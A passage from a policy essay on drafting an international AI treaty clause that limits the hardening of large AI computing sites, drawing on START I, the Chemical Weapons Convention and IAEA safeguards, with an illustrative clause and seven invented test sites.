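The two uses need very different amounts of bandwidth. A group that reads and writes a million tokens a second, sending each as 32 bits, would need 0.032 Gbit/s, less than many home internet connections provide. Sharing updates to a trillion-parameter model every ten seconds would take 1,600 Gbit/s, 50,000 times as much.

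A group working alone would also be too slow to matter, since 128 H100s at 40 percent utilization would need about 63 years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. They might not have enough memory either. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a trillion-parameter model would need some 200 H100s, although 128 could hold five copies of it for inference. But by the same rule, 128 of Nvidia's B300 chips, with 288 gigabytes each, would have enough memory to train a model of more than two trillion parameters. The treaty should therefore limit a group's total memory as well as its number of chips.

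Scher and Thiergart judge the approach "likely implementable with minor modifications to existing technology." Inspectors would need physical access and ongoing surveillance but would not need to see the operator's code, so the method is less intrusive than re-running the declared work.

That judgment dates from November 2024, and training methods that need little communication have improved since. If the treaty allowed each group 0.1 Gbit/s, three times what the text traffic in the example requires, a full exchange of a trillion parameters would take 44 hours. If developers could compress the updates a hundredfold, it would take 27 minutes, or 160 ten-second training steps. That is far more than the 24 steps over which Google's decoupled method spread each exchange, but it is not obviously impossible. A site with 100,000 chips would also have to coordinate 782 groups, and no published experiment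 appears to show how well training works with so many.

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would let its technical body impose similar restrictions, an idea based on "the algorithms of 2025." It would also restrict research on distributed training that would help developers escape monitoring. A treaty limited to hardening and concealment would not restrict this research, so its bandwidth limit would have to become stricter as distributed training methods improved, until it began to interfere with ordinary service.

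The limit would immediately disrupt some services. A thousand simultaneous video streams at 5 megabits per second need 5 Gbit/s, 50 times the example's limit. Loading a new trillion-parameter model through the restricted connection would take the same 44 hours as an exchange, unless inspectors supervised a faster temporary link. Companies could no longer train models at night on chips that serve customers by day.

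Nobody has shown that the restriction would stop an operator determined to evade it either. At the 100,000-chip site, inspectors would have to check 782 external connections and make sure no hidden cable bypassed them. Baker and colleagues list tamper-proof server enclosures among the equipment that engineers still have to design and manufacture. Scher and Thiergart suggest attaching a processor to each AI chip, which could control which other chips the AI chip communicates with. They think one version could be ready for retrofitting after less than two years of design and testing.

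The larger weakness for a hardening limit is that the restriction does not address dangerous inference. Thousands of automated researchers could work inside these groups and exchange text through the permitted connection. MIRI's drafters accept that this kind of work is much harder to verify than training. They thought it mattered less because, as of August 2025, existing systems did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence substantially through inference. A drafter in late 2026 has less reason to rely on that judgment. Even a perfect bandwidth limit would show only that a site could not efficiently take part in large training runs.

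Scher and Thiergart also call for early work on chips that can only do inference. A site with these chips would be harder to convert than one with restricted cables, since the operator would have to replace the chips. Inference-only chips would also leave the problem of automated researchers unsolved.

### Keeping AI chips apart from other hardware

Design features are least useful in a mixed building, such as one that houses both a training cluster and a bank's servers. Article V of MIRI's draft would reduce the number of such buildings by having states "aim to avoid co-locating AI chips with non-ancillary non-AI computer hardware" in declared facilities. The word "non-ancillary" lets an AI site keep the ordinary processors that supply its chips with data. But the draft's list of definitions does not explain the term, so an operator could claim that a large customer database was ancillary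 to the chatbot that searched it.

The drafters worry that mixing AI chips with other hardware would make it harder to verify what the chips are doing. But they concede that requiring separation is not strictly necessary and "may not be desired", because AI chips often share buildings with other computers and moving them could cause more trouble than monitoring the mixed hardware.

They cite START I as a precedent and describe it as forbidding states to keep intercontinental missiles at space-launch sites. The actual rule, in Article IV of the US Department of State's *START Treaty*, is less strict. It allows limited numbers of missiles at these facilities because a state may use converted missiles to launch satellites. Each side may have up to five facilities with a combined total of 20 launchers, no more than ten of them silos or mobile launchers. A facility may not hold more missiles than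 it has launchers. Space-launch facilities may not overlap missile bases and must be at least 100 kilometers from bases with silos. Another article forbids flight tests from these facilities with reentry vehicles, which carry warheads back through the atmosphere.

This would be a better model for data centers than a complete ban on mixing. An ordinary commercial site could keep a limited number of AI chips, perhaps to detect fraud or answer customers, and still be free to protect its building. If it had more than that, the owner would have to move the AI chips elsewhere or accept the hardening limit for the whole building.

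Russia's use of its missile base at Dombarovsky shows that a separation rule can depend on how a state labels its sites. In July 2006, Russian crews launched a private company's spacecraft from the base on a converted missile, although the base had 40 deployed missiles that January. This apparently did not break START I, probably because its separation rule applied only to places that a state had listed as space-launch facilities. A data center rule should depend on what is in the building, whether or not the owner has registered it as an AI site.

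The necessary distance depends on the kind of protection. A separate building is enough for a rule about roofs, because the bank can reinforce its own roof without covering the AI chips next door. But air defense interceptors beside the bank would also protect a training site across the road, so the treaty would have to ban them near covered sites or require a gap larger than the interceptors' range.

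START I also required storage areas for bombers' nuclear weapons to be at least 100 kilometers from air bases whose bombers carried only non-nuclear weapons. A treaty that exempted sites with restricted bandwidth could similarly require the fast switches and cables needed to convert those sites to be stored far from them. Trucks could cover 100 kilometers in a few hours, but the deliveries and rewiring would give a rival some chance to notice.

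Separation in time would be cheaper than separate buildings. In the 1978 Standing Consultative Commission agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union committed not to test air defense and ABM equipment at the same time at the same range. A cloud company might similarly propose running its AI chips and ordinary servers at different times. That could make power readings easier to interpret, but it would not help with a limit on hardening, because a concrete roof protects the AI chips no matter when they run.

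The cost of physical separation depends mostly on the size threshold. A cluster of 50,000 H100s needs 72.5 MW, at about 1.45 kW of IT load per chip, which is several times what a traditional data center uses. A tenant that large usually needs its own building, so requiring separation would cost a colocation company little. MIRI's limit of 16 chips, which need about 23 kW, would extend the rule to tenants with a few racks. MIRI suggests that these owners could move their chips to a larger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

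Physical separation would burden large cloud companies more, because they often put AI chips close to the databases their customers want to analyze. A distance of 100 kilometers adds about a millisecond to each exchange over fiber. Users wouldn't notice that delay in a chatbot's answer, but a program that made a thousand exchanges in sequence would take an extra second. The companies would also need more land, staff and grid connections, and might wait years for the grid connections.

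An AI treaty could spread the expense of separation by requiring it only for buildings begun after a fixed date. Similarly, SALT II's rule that new launchers for multiple-warhead missiles must look different from other launchers did not require changes to construction programs already underway when the treaty was signed. Under the AI treaty, existing mixed sites above the threshold would have to stay unhardened until their owners moved the AI chips out, so a bank that wanted a reinforced server room would have to rent it somewhere else.

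## Combining the criteria and testing them on hard cases

None of the criteria works well alone. A chip count misses a large cluster that a state has split among small sites, a power threshold includes buildings full of ordinary servers, and a state can declare a false purpose. A drafter has to combine the tests, and joining them with "and" or "or" can change which facilities the treaty covers as much as the thresholds do.

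### Joining the tests

Suppose a clause uses three tests, each of which flags 90 percent of strategic sites and wrongly flags 10 percent of ordinary ones. If their errors are independent and a site must meet all three, the clause covers 73 percent of strategic sites (0.9³) and 0.1 percent of ordinary ones. If meeting any one test is enough, it covers 99.9 percent of strategic sites and 27 percent of ordinary ones (1 − 0.9³). Real tests are not independent, since a site with many chips also draws a lot of power. The gap between the two versions would therefore be smaller.

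"And" also makes evasion easier, because a state has to defeat only one test. If a clause covers sites that have more than 50,000 chips and whose declared purpose is training, a state can exempt a site by lying about its purpose. With "or", the state has to get below every threshold, but the clause also covers ordinary cloud companies that exceed any one of them. A drafter should therefore put "or" between tests that a state could manipulate, and use "and" only to narrow a test with a fact that the other side can check. For example, "more than 75 MW and equipped for computing" excludes smelters, and an inspector can confirm in an hour that a building is a smelter.

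A named list of sites is the easiest test to apply, but it goes out of date. A list of every known site above 100,000 H100-equivalents would have grown from one entry in September 2024 to at least 25 by late November 2026. The host state would probably have to consent to each addition, and nobody can list a hidden site. A list still helps with sites that both governments already regard as strategic, because it settles whether the treaty covers them.

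Lists can also explain a formula. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* ends its definition of a covered chip cluster with examples, including three eight-chip H100 servers in one building and "every supercomputer". A company unsure how to apply the formula can look for its own equipment among the examples, and the formula still covers machines that are not listed.

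### How the chemical and nuclear treaties draw the line

The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with a similar problem, because many ingredients of chemical weapons also have ordinary industrial uses. It defines toxic chemicals as weapons unless a state intends them for permitted purposes, "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes." The permitted purposes include industry, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and military uses that do not involve poisoning people.

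The condition about quantities makes the purpose test usable because nobody has to prove what an operator intended. If a bank says that its reinforced basement is for backup and has AI chips there to detect fraud, 200 chips would fit that explanation but 20,000 would not.

The convention also raises a plant's duties in steps. It groups chemicals into lists, called schedules, by how dangerous they are and how widely industry uses them. The thresholds below come from the *Annex on Implementation and Verification* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, with those for Schedule 3 from another part of the annex.

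| Chemicals | A plant site must declare above | Inspectors may visit above |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2A, specially marked | 1 kg a year | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2A, others | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2B | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

British guidance for companies, *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), says the declaration levels for Schedule 2 chemicals are one-tenth of the inspection levels. States must also list plant sites that make more than 200 tonnes a year of unscheduled organic chemicals, or 30 tonnes if a plant's product contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site.

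An AI treaty could use the same steps. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to be declared to the other side, one with 10,000 would also be subject to inspection, and only a site above 50,000 would have to stay unhardened. A company just above the lowest threshold would only have to file a declaration, but these declarations would still show the rival when a group of small sites was growing.

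Schedule 2 declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention cover any plant that passed the threshold in any of the previous three years or expects to pass it next year. Looking back three years would stop an AI operator from escaping the treaty by emptying a site for a few months. A bunker takes more than a year to build, so one year's notice would be too short, and the operator should declare it before excavation starts.

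The convention's inspection rules would need fewer changes. Inspectors give 48 hours' notice, stay for up to 96 hours, and visit a Schedule 2 site no more than twice a year. They set the frequency partly by how easily the plant could switch to making weapons. An AI operator could stop a training run in 48 hours but would struggle to remove 50,000 chips, so this notice period would suit a rule about buildings better than one about workloads.

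The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapons production facility as equipment or a building "designed, constructed or used" for such production at any time since January 1, 1946. A state therefore cannot exclude a factory by cleaning it before inspectors arrive. The definition excludes plants with a capacity below 1 tonne. It also excludes plants where the chemical is an unavoidable by-product, provided that it makes up no more than 3 percent of the output and the plant is subject to declaration and inspection.

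The definitions at the start of the annex, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, also distinguish specialized buildings from standard ones and apply both terms to underground structures. A standard building follows "prevailing industry standards." Chemical engineering standards presumably change slowly enough for that phrase to work. An AI treaty would need to attach a fixed date to it, as with any baseline taken from current practice.

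The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programs, counts a site as a facility if it is either a listed type or uses enough nuclear material. Its standard safeguards agreement of 1972 lists reactors, critical facilities, plants for conversion, fuel fabrication, reprocessing or isotope separation, and separate storage installations. Any other location counts if it customarily uses more than one effective kilogram of nuclear material. Plutonium counts at its full weight, while uranium enriched to 1 percent or more counts as its weight multiplied by the square of its enrichment. One effective kilogram is therefore 1 kilogram of plutonium, about 1.2 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent, or 400 kilograms enriched to 5 percent.

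The weighting counts uranium by its usefulness, as H100-equivalents do for chips. The word "customarily" would be a mistake in an AI treaty, because a large cluster could finish a frontier run in a month and its operator could call that month exceptional. Smaller amounts of nuclear material also remain under safeguards, but the places that hold them have lighter rules.

### Sites that nobody declared

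Each of these definitions becomes circular when a state hides a site. The clause covers a building because of the chips inside, but only someone who has been inside can count them. A rival that finds a guarded tunnel with a large power cable cannot show that the treaty covers it, and the host can refuse a visit on the grounds that the site is not covered.

The seabed would be one of the hardest places to count chips. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, published in September 2026, examines whether a state could train a frontier model there on 100,000 H100-equivalents. The site would draw 150 to 200 MW, which existing types of submarine cable can carry, and seawater would cool the chips. It would need 75 to 100 sealed pods of 2 MW each, spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares. Each pod would use far more power than the 240 kW that Microsoft's test module used off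 Orkney between 2018 and 2020.

Repairs are the main obstacle. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would stop about every half hour. Technicians often fix such faults by reseating a connector or cleaning a fiber, but with current designs they would first have to raise the pod. A state could install a lot of spare equipment instead, but the study expects severe delays even then.

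A working underwater site would be hard to find. In a current faster than about 0.17 meters per second, the warming at the surface would be smaller than natural variation. A listening buoy would have to be within roughly 5 to 20 kilometers of the site, usually inside the host's territorial waters, and the transformers would sound like those of a wind farm or a pumping station. Satellites cannot see pods 30 meters down, but they can watch the shipyards able to build pressure hulls and the 20 to 30 ships thought capable of laying heavy power cables. If the state laid its cable before the treaty, it would be too late to observe that work, though repeated repair trips might still reveal the site.

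The study ranks the seabed far behind underground sites and ordinary industrial buildings as a hiding place, partly because of the need for repairs. Technicians can walk into an underground site, and a state can supply it with off-grid power and pass the digging off as mining. The ranking is a judgment based on engineering constraints, since nobody has tested how long each kind of site would stay hidden.

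Putting an AI facility on the seabed or in a plain industrial building hides it but does not protect it from attack. The study notes that underwater speakers can disrupt hard drives and that saboteurs blew up the Nord Stream gas pipelines in 2022. The clause therefore has to forbid concealment even when a facility is not hardened.

Commercial underwater data centers are too small to be much of a problem for the treaty. The Chinese company Highlander plans 100 modules off Hainan, totaling 2 exaFLOPS (2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s). If that figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it is about the computing power of 2,000 H100s.

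Existing proposals only partly settle what should happen when a state finds an undeclared site. In the MIRI draft, a state that discovers an unreported training run must report it and halt it until the technical body approves. Halting the run would leave any hardening of the site in place. The draft also says that unauthorized development beyond its limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence." Koopmanschap and Barten would bring hidden chips under monitoring or dismantle them, but they leave open how other states should respond to the violation.

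Baker and colleagues suggest treating a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as nuclear inspectors do, or as a procedural violation itself. A hardening limit could go further and shift the burden of proof. Once a state presented credible evidence of a large undeclared computing site, the treaty would treat the site as covered until the host showed otherwise. This presumption would have to take effect without a vote. The MIRI draft requires its Executive Council to approve challenge inspections by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own bunker.

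The host should be able to rebut the presumption without revealing unrelated secrets. Suppose the suspicious tunnel is a military command post with power and cooling for 5 MW of computing equipment. At 1.45 kW per chip, it could not run more than about 3,400 H100s, so inspectors could clear it by examining the cables, generators and cooling plant without entering the command rooms. A rival would still learn something about the post, and might make accusations to get that information. A yearly limit on accusations would discourage this.

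### Exemptions with a ceiling

A threshold of 50,000 already excludes almost every bank and hospital. They need an exemption only when their servers are on the grounds of a covered campus or when their AI chips belong to a cloud network that the clause counts as one facility. The same is true of some classified and underground sites.

The treaty could exempt a separate building for backup servers if it holds no more than 500 H100-equivalents. At 40 percent utilization, that many chips would need about 16 years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. A fixed number is safer than a share like the chemical treaty's 3 percent, because 3 percent of a 100 MW site is 3 MW, enough for about 2,100 H100s. A chip limit alone would still let a state put the training cluster's generators or coordinating servers in a neighboring building that it claims is a bank, and bury them. The exempt building must therefore contain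 nothing the cluster needs to run.

The exemption for classified government computing is the one most likely to let a state hide a training site behind military secrecy. The IAEA's agreement again offers a model. It lets a state withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for a military use other than explosives, such as a submarine reactor, but the state must keep the agency informed of the material's total quantity and composition. An AI treaty could likewise let a state keep its classified workloads secret while requiring it to declare the facilities' addresses and number of chips. If the treaty limited these chips to 10,000 H100-equivalents per country, they would need almost ten months to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. Governments do not publish how many AI chips they use for secret work, so negotiators might find that 10,000 was already too few.

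Existing underground colocation could keep its protection if the site was already operating on a fixed date, say January 1, 2026, and held no more than 5,000 H100-equivalents. The owner could replace equipment but could not add underground space. Without the cutoff date, a state could open new data centers in mines and rent them to companies it controlled.

Limits per site do not stop a state from building more exempt sites, so the exemptions also need a national cap. The IAEA's agreement lets a state exempt a total of up to 1 kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium from safeguards nationwide, under a formula that again gives less weight to weakly enriched uranium. A national cap of 25,000 H100-equivalents would serve the same purpose. If a government seized all the exempt chips and managed to use them as one cluster, 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 117 days at 16-bit precision and perhaps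 half that at 8-bit. The government would have to ration the allowance, and colocation companies could use it up, leaving none for a hospital.

The MIRI draft's own exceptions are more flexible. Its technical body may authorize larger training runs for medical technology, self-driving vehicles or safety evaluations, with no fixed maximum. An exemption for a bunker needs a firmer limit because it has to be right before construction starts.

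### An illustrative clause

The clause below is the author's own illustration. No government or researcher has proposed it, and a negotiator could reasonably change every number.

1. The treaty covers any facility with more than 50,000 H100-equivalents of AI chips, whether in use or in storage. It also covers any computing site with power and cooling for an IT load above 75 MW, and any site named in the annex. A state may remove a site from the 75 MW group by showing that it has no more than 25,000 H100-equivalents and accepting that number as a permanent limit.
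2. Sites with at least 1,000 H100-equivalents each count as one facility if the same owner, operator or user controls their AI chips and the sites can exchange more than 0.1 Gbit/s. A building that coordinates their work is part of the facility.
3. Each state shall declare every site with at least 1,000 H100-equivalents before construction begins, or within 30 days if the site already exists. This applies on land, underground and under water, anywhere under the state's jurisdiction or control. Sites with at least 10,000 shall also admit inspectors.
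4. The treaty exempts the following, up to a total of 25,000 H100-equivalents in each state:
   - separate buildings for bank or hospital backup, with up to 500 each and no equipment on which a covered facility depends
   - classified government computing, up to 10,000 in the whole state
   - underground colocation sites operating on January 1, 2026, with up to 5,000 each and no added underground space
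5. If a state presents credible evidence that an undeclared site has at least 1,000 H100-equivalents, or supports an IT load of at least 10 MW, the treaty covers that site until the host shows that it falls outside paragraphs 1 and 2. The host shall admit inspectors within five days and shall move no equipment before then. Each state may do this ten times a year.
6. Removing the chips from a covered facility does not end its coverage for three years.

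The 75 MW figure is roughly what 50,000 H100s need. It is meant to cover a bunker before the chips arrive, and the permanent limit lets a company with a large building of ordinary servers leave the group. The link speed comes from the earlier estimate that exchanging a trillion parameters would take 44 hours at 0.1 Gbit/s. Almost any business connection is faster, so whether paragraph 2 applies depends mostly on who controls the chips.

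### Seven invented sites

The sites below are invented, and each is designed to be a hard case for at least one criterion. All use H100s. The last column gives the author's judgment of whether a rival would have good reason to want the site exposed.

| Site | AI chips | IT load | Tenants | Protection, built or planned | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gigawatt training campus | 490,000 | 710 MW, or 1 GW with cooling | One AI developer | Missile interceptors | Strategic |
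| Three-zone cloud region | 20,000 per zone | 80 MW per zone, mostly for ordinary servers | Thousands, none with over 1,000 chips | Copies in every zone, reinforced roofs | Ordinary |
| Underground colocation site | 2,000 | 12 MW | 40 companies | Former mine, in use since 2015 | Ordinary |
| Twenty linked small sites | 5,000 each | 7.25 MW each | One developer behind 20 companies | Concrete roofs inside plain industrial buildings | Strategic |
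| National supercomputer | 55,000 | 80 MW | Universities and a weapons laboratory | Partly underground | Strategic |
| Converted cryptocurrency mine | 20,000, with 80,000 on order | 150 MW | One AI developer | Concrete roofs under construction | Strategic |
| Inference site running AI researchers | 200,000 | 290 MW | One AI developer | Underground halls | Strategic |

The three simpler clauses each use one criterion. The capacity clause covers any campus with more than 50,000 H100-equivalents installed. The power clause covers any campus with a computing load above 75 MW. The purpose clause covers any site that its government declares to be mainly for training AI models. Only the gigawatt campus has such a declaration. The stated purpose of each of the other strategic sites is serving customers, doing science or mining cryptocurrency.

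| Site | Capacity | Power | Purpose | Illustrative clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gigawatt training campus | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Three-zone cloud region | Outside | Covered, wrongly | Outside | Covered, wrongly |
| Underground colocation site | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Twenty linked small sites | Missed | Missed | Missed | Covered |
| National supercomputer | Covered | Covered | Missed | Covered |
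| Converted cryptocurrency mine | Missed | Covered | Missed | Covered |
| Inference site running AI researchers | Covered | Covered | Missed | Covered |
| Over-coverage | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Under-coverage | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

These counts compare wordings and do not estimate how often each clause would fail in practice. Including fifty ordinary bank sites would have improved the results in every column. The table also does not account for detection, so the twenty small sites count as covered even though a rival might never find them.

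Two of the judgments are debatable. The supercomputer is classed as strategic because it has a fast network across the whole machine and a government could reassign it overnight, but its scientists would call its coverage a mistake. If it were classed as ordinary, the illustrative clause would wrongly cover two sites. The cloud region is classed as ordinary, but it could be classed as strategic, since a government could evict the customers and use all 60,000 chips. In that case, the illustrative clause would make no errors, the capacity clause would miss three sites, and the purpose clause would miss five.

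### Repairing the errors

The capacity clause does not cover the cryptocurrency mine because only 20,000 chips have arrived. Counting the chips that a site could hold would cover the mine, but it would also cover the whole cloud region, because each zone could hold about 55,000 chips if its owner replaced the ordinary servers. Paragraph 1 therefore lets an owner accept a permanent limit. The drawback is that inspections must continue at sites that may never hold many AI chips.

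It misses the twenty small sites because it counts each campus separately. Lowering the threshold to just under 5,000 would cover them, along with each zone of the cloud region, but the developer could respond by building more and smaller sites. Counting the sites together works better, but someone has to prove that one developer is behind all twenty companies.

The power clause wrongly covers the cloud region because it counts electricity for ordinary servers. If it counted only the AI chips' share, each zone would count as 29 MW and would not be covered. But inspectors would then need a separate meter inside the building, and the rule would no longer cover an empty bunker. The clause also misses the twenty small sites, at 7.25 MW each. A threshold of 7 MW would include them, but it would also cover the underground colocation site and probably hundreds of ordinary data centers worldwide.

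A drafter could repair the purpose clause one site at a time. Adding "or automated AI research" would cover the inference site if its owner declared the work honestly, and adding "or planned for training" would cover the mine. The supercomputer would need "or capable of training", which turns the purpose test into a capacity test. No wording about purpose would cover the twenty small sites while their owners lie about them. Each addition would also require inspectors to establish another fact about what people do or intend.

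The illustrative clause covers the cloud region because one company controls all three zones and fast links join them. By the same reasoning, it would cover that company's small site in a provincial city if the site had more than 1,000 AI chips. The drafter could exclude chips rented to outside customers if no customer had more than 1,000. Each zone would then count separately, and the company could accept the permanent limit of 25,000 chips for each. But inspectors would have to see customer lists, and the developer behind the twenty small sites could pose as a hundred customers with 1,000 chips each.

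A drafter should probably accept this error. The region survives disasters mainly by keeping copies in several zones, which the clause does not forbid. The company would lose the reinforced roofs over its AI halls, but it could still put its bank customers' backup servers in a separate, protected building. It could also keep trade secrets that do not affect whether a facility is covered.

Suppose a cloud company owns 1,200 of the 2,000 AI chips at the colocation site and connects them to a much larger network. Without the exemption for existing underground sites, Paragraph 2 would then cover the mine and all 40 tenants. The drawback of the exemption is that it leaves 2,000 protected chips in a place where a state might one day want them.

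The seven sites leave out one case. Two unrelated companies could each harden a site with 45,000 H100s and less than 75 MW of power, and the clause would count the sites separately. After leaving the treaty, their government could take over both sites, connect them, and perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 33 days. A national ceiling on all AI chips in hardened buildings would cover this case without requiring proof that the companies were linked. But inspectors would then need to know what kind of roof covered every site with at least 1,000 chips, including the many that satellites cannot pick out, and chips hardened by one company would reduce the number that others could harden.
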